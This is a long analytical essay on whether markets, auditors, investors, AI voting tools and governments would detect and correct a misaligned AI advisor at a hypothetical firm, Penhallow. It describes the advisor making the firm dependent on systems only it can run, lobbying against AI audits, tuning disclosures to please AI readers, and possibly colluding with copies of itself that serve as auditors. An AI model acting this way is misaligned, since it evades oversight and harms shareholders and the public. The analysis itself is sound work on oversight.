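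They first compared each home before and after its purchase, using other homes to allow for general trends. The death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide some of the harm.

To get around this, the economists used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. How close a patient lived to a private equity home strongly predicted whether they went there, but had no visible connection with how ill they were. Comparing patients by distance, the economists found that going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11% of the average. Since the average was around 15%, that is between one and two extra deaths for every 100 patients.

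Other changes at the homes help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' official quality ratings fell. Interest payments more than tripled, while reported profits didn't change. Some patients did slightly better, and the homes added registered nurses, who mostly look after the sickest. The study can't fully rule out that private equity firms chose homes that differed from the rest in ways the data don't show.

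Gupta and colleagues cite several more favourable studies. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity owners increased nursing staff where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they didn't. Other studies found that private equity homes did as well as other homes or better during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2016 study of restaurant chains in Florida, Bernstein and Sheen found that health inspectors recorded cleaner and safer restaurants after buyouts. The new owners probably caused the improvement, because it was larger in restaurants that the chains ran themselves than in franchised ones, where the owners had less control.

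A diner who gets food poisoning won't come back, and an inspector can close the kitchen. A frail patient can't easily judge a nursing home or move to another, and the government provides about three-quarters of the average home's revenue. These studies fit the view that a demanding owner improves what customers can judge and cuts back on the rest. Such an owner probably wouldn't let an AI advisor waste its money, but might not object if the advisor's plans harmed others.

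### FTX's investors

Jensen had in mind owners who control a company, but many private companies have dozens of investors with small stakes, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, put $275 million into FTX and its American affiliate between October 2021 and January 2022. According to Temasek's *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022), it first spent eight months reviewing audited accounts that showed a profit, hiring outside lawyers and cybersecurity specialists, and interviewing employees and other investors.

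Temasek did ask whether FTX was properly separate from Alameda Research, a trading firm also owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX gave Temasek legally binding assurances that it was, but Alameda was spending FTX customers' money.

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's finances, which depended heavily on a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. John Ray, who had overseen Enron's bankruptcy, took over as chief executive and wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", as Fortune (2022) reports.

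Temasek owned about 1% of FTX and had no board seat. Temasek says investors don't normally examine a company as thoroughly for such a small stake as they would when buying control. The investment was only 0.09% of its portfolio. FTX's venture capital investors could have demanded board seats, but Fortune says they left Bankman-Fried in charge with almost no outside oversight. Each investor may also have been somewhat reassured by the others' involvement, since Temasek lists FTX's earlier backers among its reasons for investing.

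Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, raised more than $700 million from private investors before the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2015 that it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines.

Both cases show that rich and experienced investors can ask sensible questions and believe false answers. They don't prove that fraud is more common at private companies, because much fraud at listed companies goes undetected. The customers who brought down FTX could withdraw their money within hours, but a pump maker's customers can't.

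### AI developers before and after listing

The companies that supply AI advisors might notice a model steering many clients in the same direction, so it matters what they have to disclose. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its October prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares. Its operating loss was only $693 million.

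Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On the first half's revenue alone, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. A private company would have had little reason to publish such a figure. The prospectus also covered incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, but Anthropic had already described those publicly while it was private.

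In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and makes alignment sound like an ordinary business problem. Securities law requires a company to tell investors about risks to their investment, which isn't the same as warning the public about dangers to them.

The new shareholders can see more than outsiders could before, but they have almost no power. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". An activist couldn't win a proxy contest, and nobody could take over the company against the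 founders' wishes. Shareholders can still sell, and short sellers can bet against the company.

Similar arrangements are spreading. According to Lichtenberg, 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. This hasn't obviously hurt investors. Shares in technology companies with more than one class have on average outperformed comparable shares in their first three years.

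Shareholders' weakness could even be an advantage when harm is profitable. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as having no financial interest in the company, so they could object to a plan that ordinary shareholders might welcome, such as strategy C, the campaign against AI audits. It is hard to say how strong this check is. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Earlier in October, loops (2026) had pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust wasn't public.

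OpenAI is the largest AI developer that remains private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it had expected. So private investors can push a price down too, though the public hears about it mainly through the press. Google and Meta are listed, as is SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June 2026. But a large company can report its AI work as a small part of its whole business.

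Penhallow couldn't learn from any prospectus whether its advisor was misaligned. But if a listed supplier found that its model was steering clients, and then misled investors about it, shareholders could sue once the news came out and its share price fell.

### The three strategies at a private Penhallow

Strategy A is the one a private owner would most likely catch sooner. The public might never learn what Penhallow paid for the software company, but the owner would have to approve the price, and private equity firms value companies for a living. The deal could still go through if the owner shared the chief executive's enthusiasm for AI or consulted the same advisor.

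Strategy C would be a little harder to trace. The lobbying rules are the same for private companies, but Penhallow would no longer have public shareholders who could ask about its donations. Its owner might control 30 companies that would all have to pay for AI audits, which would give the owner more reason than Penhallow to support the campaign.

Strategy B would be the hardest for outsiders to see, because even the rise in profits would be private. The owner would see the rise and would probably be delighted, because there is $360 million of interest to pay each year and it plans to sell the company in about five years. The owner might also recommend the same systems to its other 29 companies.

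The sale would give a buyer a strong reason to look further, because the buyer would inherit Penhallow's dependence on the advisor. Before paying $12 billion, it could spend months questioning managers and reading records that shareholders in a listed company never see. It might well ask whether Penhallow could still run its purchasing without the advisor. Unlike Bankman-Fried, the chief executive would not want to lie, but by then she might not know the answer.

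## Do AI tools make the outside checkers stronger or weaker?

A buyer who spends months on Penhallow's records can read almost everything, but most outsiders have to be selective. Auditors check samples of invoices, and investors missed changes of wording in public reports that Cohen and colleagues later found informative. AI makes reading much faster, which should help every outsider whose main problem is a lack of time. The critics who expected shareholders to have their own AI advisors were counting on something like this.

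### What checkers can do with cheap reading

Investors have long used software to read company reports. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Much of the early software only counted words, but a language model can compare what a company says in one place with what it does in another. *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Cao and Chen, 2025) describes how AI tools can infer a company's strategy from job advertisements and calls with investors, which companies hadn't considered sensitive.

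This could let outsiders see strategy B, the move onto systems that only the advisor can run. If Penhallow stopped advertising for purchasing managers and began hiring people to maintain AI systems, someone using a model to read every pump maker's job advertisements might notice within weeks.

AI can also search thousands of companies for anomalies. Suppose 400 of 4,000 listed companies are committing fraud, in line with Dyck et al.'s estimate, and a hypothetical tool flags 80% of the fraudulent companies and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 320 fraudulent companies and 360 honest ones, so an investigator who picked a flagged company at random would find fraud 47% of the time, compared with 10% without the tool.

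A much larger share of the tool's flags would be wrong if the problem were rarer. If only 40 companies had a harmful, misaligned advisor, a tool with the same error rates would flag 32 of them, along with 396 companies that didn't have one. Nobody could train a tool to detect these advisors yet, because there are no known cases for it to learn from.

Regulators were searching company accounts this way before language models became common. In September 2020 the SEC announced the first cases from a programme that used data analysis to look for manipulated earnings per share. Interface, a flooring company, paid $5 million, and the bank Fulton Financial paid $1.5 million. Penhallow's earnings would be genuine, so such a search would find nothing wrong.

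### Early results from audits and shareholder votes

In November 2026 KPMG said it had carried out its first AI-based audit of a company listed in Britain, a member of the FTSE 250 index of medium-sized companies. The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports KPMG's view that the AI asked better questions than the firm's accountants about parts of the client's finances and examined some issues in more depth. People still had to intervene, and this was a single pilot that KPMG assessed itself.

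The *Thematic Review* (2025) by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools. Most firms had well-established ways of testing a tool before auditors used it, but they were still developing ways to measure whether the tools improved audits. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) quotes the regulator's finding that there was "no formal monitoring" of the tools' effect on audit quality. KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain replied that this effect was subjective.

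The regulator's inspections show no obvious improvement in audit quality. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026), a commentary on the latest results, reports that 79% of 116 inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. Some weaknesses were in areas that depend heavily on judgement. These figures can't isolate the effect of AI, which might have prevented a decline.

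The data on shareholder votes are better. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, trained a machine-learning model on votes at American companies and the abnormal returns around them. For each later proposal, the model predicted the return if the proposal passed and if it failed, and recommended the outcome with the higher predicted return. The economists studied only close votes, where the result surprises investors and partly depends on luck. When the result matched the model's recommendation, the three-day abnormal return was about one percentage point higher, which would be worth $80 million at Penhallow. A year later, those companies also had faster growth in sales and productivity.

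According to the model, shareholders supported management too often, which is useful for outside checkers to know. But the model's objective was the share price, and it was more likely than the established voting advisers to oppose environmental and social proposals. It would therefore be unlikely to oppose strategy C, the campaign against AI audits.

AI can also check the outside checkers. *Beyond Bias*, by Lee and Souther, used a model to apply the published guidelines of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest firm that advises investors on how to vote. The model agreed with ISS on 79% of shareholder proposals. Disagreements were more likely when the company had hired a governance consultant, often ISS itself, which suggests that consultants may influence ISS's recommendations.

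### Companies write for machine readers

Companies know that software reads their reports, and they have changed how they write. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents. Older, general-purpose lists had wrongly counted ordinary business terms such as "liability" as negative. If companies were writing for software, those whose reports were most often read by machines should have begun avoiding the words on the new list, but not words that only the older lists counted as negative.

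Cao, Jiang and their co-authors found this pattern, and a similar response after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that investors could use to judge tone. Companies that needed outside financing adjusted their wording more. Voice-analysis software also rated managers at companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

Public relations firms now sell advice on writing disclosures for AI readers. Everything-PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) explains how to draft filings so that AI systems extract a company's claims and figures cleanly. This could make reports clearer, but the same skill helps a company that wants to mislead.

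In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked four chatbots how to vote in contests between activist shareholders and boards from 2023 to 2025. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, and leading news outlets only 6%. The chatbots almost never cited the long presentations in which activists set out their evidence. The three researchers work for Kekst CNC, which advises companies on communications, and they suggest further research into whether companies should "flood the zone" with press releases.

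Without writing anything false, Penhallow's advisor could draft the announcement of strategy A (the overpriced software acquisition), test it on the models that investors are likely to use, and revise it until those models rated it favorably.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose an auditor, a rating agency and an investor each miss a certain kind of problem half the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all rely on one model and make identical errors, all three miss it 50% of the time, the same as a single checker.

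Real checkers fall somewhere in between. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, even though a different company built each model. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

To see what that could mean for the three checkers, assume that they all share a single judgement with probability *c* and otherwise judge independently. The chance that all three miss the problem is then

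0.5*c* + 0.125(1 − *c*),

and *c* is also the correlation between any two checkers' errors.

| Correlation of errors | All three checkers miss | All ten checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 (typical of human forecasters) | 20% | 10% |
| 0.77 (the three AI models) | 41% | 39% |
| 1 (identical) | 50% | 50% |

Hiring seven more checkers barely helps when the correlation is 0.77. The table is only an illustration, because forecasting an event differs from spotting a flaw in a company's plan, and GPT-4o is an old model.

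*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

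Taking a majority vote among many models doesn't solve this. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. The majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Accuracy can still matter more than independence. Three checkers who all missed the same 10% of problems would do better than three independent checkers who each missed half, because the independent checkers would together miss 12.5%. If AI makes every checker much more accurate, companies could face stronger scrutiny even though the checkers miss the same problems.

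But the problems that remain would probably be ones the company's own advisor also missed, since the advisor and the checkers' AI may be similar models. Models can also overrate similar models. Kim and colleagues found that a model marking other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Panickssery and colleagues had found in 2024 that models tend to favour their own writing, and that those better at recognising it favour it more.

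If Penhallow's auditor used the same misaligned model as its chief executive, the auditor's copy might also aim to avoid scrutiny, which would be worse than if the two copies only shared a blind spot. A model from another developer would be less likely to have that aim, even if it made many of the same honest mistakes.

### Who decides how shareholders vote

Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every proposal, so many have long relied on ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis. In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which manages about $4 trillion, said it would stop using such firms for American companies. Paul Weiss' *JP Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties with ISS and Glass Lewis* calls it the first large asset manager to do so. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that J.P. Morgan's own AI platform,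 Proxy IQ, will analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers.

A day later Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, encouraged others to consider AI. ESG Dive reports that he imagined an agent reviewing hundreds of companies' voting documents "pretty much, for free". Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports that he also warned that systems able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes giving individual shareholders AI representatives too.

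Many investors had already handed their judgement to two advisory firms before they turned to machines. J.P. Morgan's portfolio managers may now think harder about votes than they did before. Half an hour on each of the 3,000 meetings would take 1,500 hours a year, which a company of that size can easily manage.

Outside checkers who rely on an AI platform risk approving whatever it recommends. Jane Sadowsky, a company director, argues in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance* (2026) that AI moves the judgement to the people who design the system, where outsiders can't see it. She gives the example of a system that confuses a board's chair with a disgraced executive of the same name. The board might learn of the mistake only from the vote, and it would have no analyst to call.

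There is no sign so far that human advisers have lost their influence to AI. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) studied votes at S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026, after J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo had adopted AI voting tools. Executive pay plans opposed by the proxy adviser ISS received 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, up from a gap of 26 points in 2025. Some of that gap may exist because ISS predicts what investors already think.

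Chatbots rely on the same advisers. In the test by Estin and colleagues, well over half of the chatbots' answers cited the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor. An investor who replaced ISS with a chatbot might therefore still get ISS's opinion indirectly.

Some investors may stop voting altogether. In 2026 the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that an index fund and its manager can agree that the manager won't vote the fund's shares. Not voting would remove a check on companies more completely than voting with the help of a mediocre AI tool would.

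### What would keep the errors independent

The easiest precaution is to use a model from a different developer, but the correlation of 0.77 among three developers' models suggests that this gives little protection against general blind spots.

Different information probably helps checkers more. An auditor who asks a bank to confirm a balance, or a short seller who interviews former employees, learns things that no summary of the company's own documents contains. Human review can help for the same reason, if reviewers form a view before reading the AI's. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2024), a study co-written by Cao and Jiang, found that an AI analyst beat most human analysts at predicting share returns. People did better than the AI on companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, and combining human and AI predictions substantially reduced extreme errors.

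Some outside checkers are testing their AI tools. *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis* describes two pilots in 2026 in which investors ran an AI voting system alongside their existing process and compared the results. The FRC found that all six big audit firms tested whether their tools worked as intended, but only two wrote down a tool's limitations when approving it.

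Testing whether a tool works also doesn't show whether it fails on the same cases as everyone else's. Estin and colleagues expect most small and medium-sized investors to use ordinary chatbots, and even large investors' own systems to run on the major models. An auditor that wanted to avoid its client's model would first have to find out which one the client used. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (2026) reports that companies now use AI for the estimates that auditors review. One copy of a model could produce the forecasts supporting Penhallow's goodwill, and another copy of the same model could check them.

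Auditors may also grow too close to their clients by sharing what their AI finds. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FRC warned that sharing such insights can threaten an auditor's independence, though it didn't ban the use of AI. If an auditor passed on its AI's suggestion for a cheaper way to run Penhallow's purchasing, it might later have to judge the results of its own advice. Boards face a similar temptation to rely on AI, but Ferreira and Li's model gives little reason to expect that directors' tools will make up for the chief executive's.

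An analyst whose software flagged that Penhallow's job advertisements were missing might ask the same software what that meant. Given the enthusiasm for AI that Trabelsi and colleagues measured, the software could well describe it as a sign of efficient automation. A former purchasing manager could tell the analyst in a ten-minute phone call that nobody still at Penhallow knew how to buy steel without the advisor.

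## Are companies corrected faster than governments?

Critics compare AI advisors to the uncles and ministers who deposed young kings. Sceptics of AI risk often reply that politics is a poor guide to business, because a badly run company loses customers and money, while a badly run state can keep collecting taxes for decades. If the sceptics are right, a misaligned advisor should do less lasting damage at Penhallow than in a government ministry.

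### Leaving and protesting

Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, distinguished leaving an organisation that disappoints you (exit) from staying and complaining (voice). Exit is much easier from a company than from a country. A Penhallow shareholder can sell in seconds, whereas an unhappy citizen has to find another country that will let them in.

But exit doesn't always lead to improvement. In the 1950s, Ireland and East Germany were losing people fast. Ireland adopted an economic plan in 1958 to give people reasons to stay, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who leave are often the ones who would have complained. In Italy before the First World War, higher emigration was associated with a lower socialist vote. At Penhallow, purchasing managers who dislike strategy B (the move onto systems that only the advisor can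 run) will tend to find other jobs, and investors who distrust it will sell, so the chief executive will hear fewer objections.

Money can leave a country more easily than people can. Hirschman quotes Montesquieu, who thought rulers governed more wisely once merchants could send their wealth abroad. On 23 September 2022, for example, Britain's new government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and investors sold pounds and government bonds. A new finance minister reversed almost all the cuts on 17 October, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation three days later. General Electric's shareholders, by contrast, had Jeffrey Immelt as chief executive for almost 16 years.

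Hirschman also saw a danger in this, because wealthy people can block taxes or reforms that most citizens want by threatening to move their money.

### Companies and governments compared

The table compares a listed company with typical democratic and authoritarian governments, though real governments vary a great deal.

| | Listed company | Democracy | Authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often outsiders can measure performance | Every trading day, with accounts every quarter or half-year | Monthly statistics and polls; elections every few years | Whenever the government publishes figures |
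| How clear the measure is | Fairly clear: profit and share price | Unclear: voters want different things | Unclear, and officials may falsify it |
| Who can leave | Shareholders at once; customers and staff more slowly | Investors easily; most residents at great cost | Sometimes nobody without permission |
| How leaders lose office | The board dismisses them | Elections, term limits, votes in parliament | Coups, death, deals among the elite |
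| Whether rivals can take over | Competitors can win customers at any time | The opposition can win the next election | Usually only by force |
| Records outsiders can get | Accounts and other required filings | Most records, on request, with exceptions | Whatever the government releases |
| Who can compel change | Boards, courts and regulators | Voters, legislatures and courts | The ruler's allies and the army |

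The share price gives companies an advantage in the first two rows, even though it often doesn't reflect gradual harm. Authoritarian governments do worst in those rows. Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with night-time lights visible from space and estimated that autocracies exaggerate yearly growth by about a third.

People who report bad news in such countries may also suffer for it. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's plan for rapid industrialisation. Mao dismissed him and continued the plan, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. But authoritarian governments can change course quickly once their leaders want to. China dropped most of its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022, less than two weeks after protests broke out in several cities.

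### How long companies and agencies last

If markets are harsher than politics, companies should disappear sooner than government agencies. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. Half disappeared within about 10 to 12 years of first reporting sales to the study's database, depending on the estimation method. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 British companies survived the 70 years after 1948.

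Government agencies close more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 of the 426 American agencies created since 1946, or 59%, had closed by the end of 1997. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 had closed, but he left out any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis counted agencies of that kind too.

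A simple calculation puts companies and agencies on the same scale. If the chance of closing is the same every year, the best estimate of that chance is

yearly rate = number of closures ÷ total years of existence,

and half of the organisations will be gone after 0.693 ÷ yearly rate. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years, a rate of 3.9% a year and a half-life of about 18 years. By the same method, Daepp and colleagues' companies had a rate of 5.8% and a half-life of about 12 years. So companies do disappear faster, but the gap is much smaller than the agencies' reputation suggests.

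Neither figure measures how fast anyone corrects mistakes. Of the companies that disappeared, 45% merged or were acquired and only 8% went bankrupt or were liquidated, although some of those that disappeared without a clear cause may also have failed. A buyer of Penhallow might keep its managers, strategy and AI advisor.

The companies were also about equally likely to disappear at every age. If competition steadily removed the badly run ones, the survivors should have become less likely to disappear over time. The problems of ageing may have cancelled out this effect, but the data show no sign of strong selection.

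Agencies often survive under another name too. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being closed was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. In Britain, ministers between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close agencies that missed their targets than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better.

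### How leaders lose office

American presidents are forced out about as often as chief executives are dismissed for poor performance. Between 1945 and 2025, four sitting presidents lost an election (Ford, Carter, George H. W. Bush and Trump), and Nixon resigned to avoid removal. That is about 6% a year, compared with the 2% to 5% of chief executives who lose their jobs for poor performance each year. Five cases are too few for a precise comparison, but they don't support the idea that business leaders are easier to remove. Presidents are also limited to two terms, and few companies have a similar limit for chief executives.

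Fixed terms make removal slow. A board can dismiss a chief executive on any day, and a parliament can bring down a prime minister almost as fast. But American voters have to wait up to four years to vote out a president, and the Senate has never convicted one.

Elections can remove even leaders who try to weaken them. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026, Journal of Democracy) examined elected leaders who eroded their countries' democracies. Elections were the most common way for them to leave, and of 20 who were replaced, 15 had successors who stopped or reversed the damage. But these leaders had spent an average of nine years in office. Hungary's Viktor Orbán had been in power for 16 years when he lost in April 2026.

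Once elections stop working, removing a leader usually depends on force or on other members of the elite. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites research in which coups accounted for about a third of leaders' exits in autocracies, more than any other cause. It also counts 106 attempts by sitting leaders to seize extra power or stay on illegally between 1945 and 2020, of which 86 succeeded. Fewer than a quarter of dictators' removals since the Second World War have led to democracy, so a successful coup usually replaces one unaccountable ruler with another.

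All this evidence concerns human leaders, whose closest advisors usually leave with them. An AI advisor could stay, so a new prime minister might consult the same model as the old one.

### Who watches more closely

Outsiders can learn far more about a democratic government's decisions than about a company's. In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the law gives the agency 20 working days to respond, though many take much longer. Most large agencies have an inspector general, an internal investigator who reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Congress can also call officials to testify. Hundreds of reporters cover the White House, while an $8 billion pump maker might get a few newspaper articles a year.

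These laws can even cover AI advice. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. A journalist has no such right to see what Penhallow's chief executive asks her advisor. In the Krafton case, the conversations became public only because the other side had a contract to sue over. American open-records law also exempts trade secrets, so the government can withhold sensitive information that a company has given it.

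Government agencies usually have to explain their decisions as well. Before an American agency adopts a major rule, it generally has to publish a draft, accept comments and give reasons, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasons are arbitrary. Courts can also act fast. In January 2017 President Trump banned travellers from seven countries, and a federal judge blocked the order nationwide a week later. The Supreme Court upheld a narrower version the following year. Penhallow could adopt strategy B without publishing anything, and a court would rarely ask whether its reasons were good.

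But the people being watched can weaken these checks. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. Eight months later a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

### Profit and votes

A check can act quickly and still push in the wrong direction. Markets push companies towards profit, and elections push governments towards what voters reward.

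Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, showed that the policies voters reward can be far from those that serve their interests. They compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When a county received more relief after disasters, the president's party gained votes there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences, earned no detectable votes.

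Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. The $15 figure is an average across past projects. The next project would probably save less, because governments may have started with the most urgent ones.

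Voters may care about prevention more than these results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans, of whom 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% the reverse. Most respondents still favoured prevention after reading arguments for relief. In actual votes, prevention measures also passed as often as other ballot measures. The researchers suspect that voters would reward politicians for prevention if they heard about it. Prevention gets less news coverage than relief, and few people notice when a flood has been prevented.

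Shareholders, like voters, can't easily reward a chief executive for a disaster she prevented. Most of the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed said they would cut spending such as maintenance to meet a profit target. Companies get feedback faster than governments, but this doesn't help much if profits leave out the same harms that voters miss.

Both systems also neglect people who have no say. Only shareholders vote in a company, so DuPont's neighbours had no influence on its decision to keep polluting. Those neighbours could vote in elections, but governments can harm foreigners and future generations, who can't.

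### Failures that nobody can replace

Harsh correction is less dangerous for companies than for governments because other companies can usually take over a failed company's work. If Penhallow went bankrupt, its shareholders would lose their money and many employees would lose their jobs, but factories could buy pumps elsewhere. When Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, people still needed courts, police and a currency, but the country had no permanent replacement until 2012.

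Citizens therefore need ways to correct a government while it keeps running, which is one reason for having so many officials who can block each other. Some companies are also hard to replace. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because they feared what would happen if the banks failed. A supplier whose AI system ran purchasing at thousands of companies could become similarly hard to replace.

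### Which mistakes companies correct faster

Companies are quickest to correct mistakes that customers notice and can respond to. Coca-Cola changed its recipe in April 1985, received thousands of complaints a day, and brought the old drink back after 79 days. Britain's poll tax, a flat charge on almost every adult, was at least as unpopular. It began in Scotland in April 1989, and the government didn't announce its abolition until March 1991. If the advisor made Penhallow's pumps worse, the company would probably find out sooner than a ministry that had made its services worse.

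For the three strategies, the comparison is less favourable to companies. Suppose an American federal agency followed the same advice as Penhallow.

In its version of strategy A, the agency would spend $1.2 billion on monitoring software. It would normally have to invite competing bids, and a losing bidder could protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, which has to decide within 100 days. The agency would usually have to suspend the contract until then. Penhallow can buy its software company as soon as its board and the competition authorities agree. Penhallow's share price might reveal the waste sooner, but the agency's losing bidders and rivals for funding have a better chance of stopping its purchase.

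Strategy B would be easier to see in government than in a company, but perhaps no easier to reverse. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that some of the federal government's most important computer systems were decades old, including one that was about 51. Agencies still depended on such systems after years of warnings from auditors. If Penhallow's dependence became expensive, a competitor might eventually replace it, but a government agency such as the tax office has no competitors.

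The sceptics' claim that companies are corrected faster than governments fails for strategy C, the campaign against AI audits, because correcting its harm to outsiders is mostly the government's job. If the campaign succeeds, officials would have to recognise that they were wrong to drop the rule before they could correct the company.
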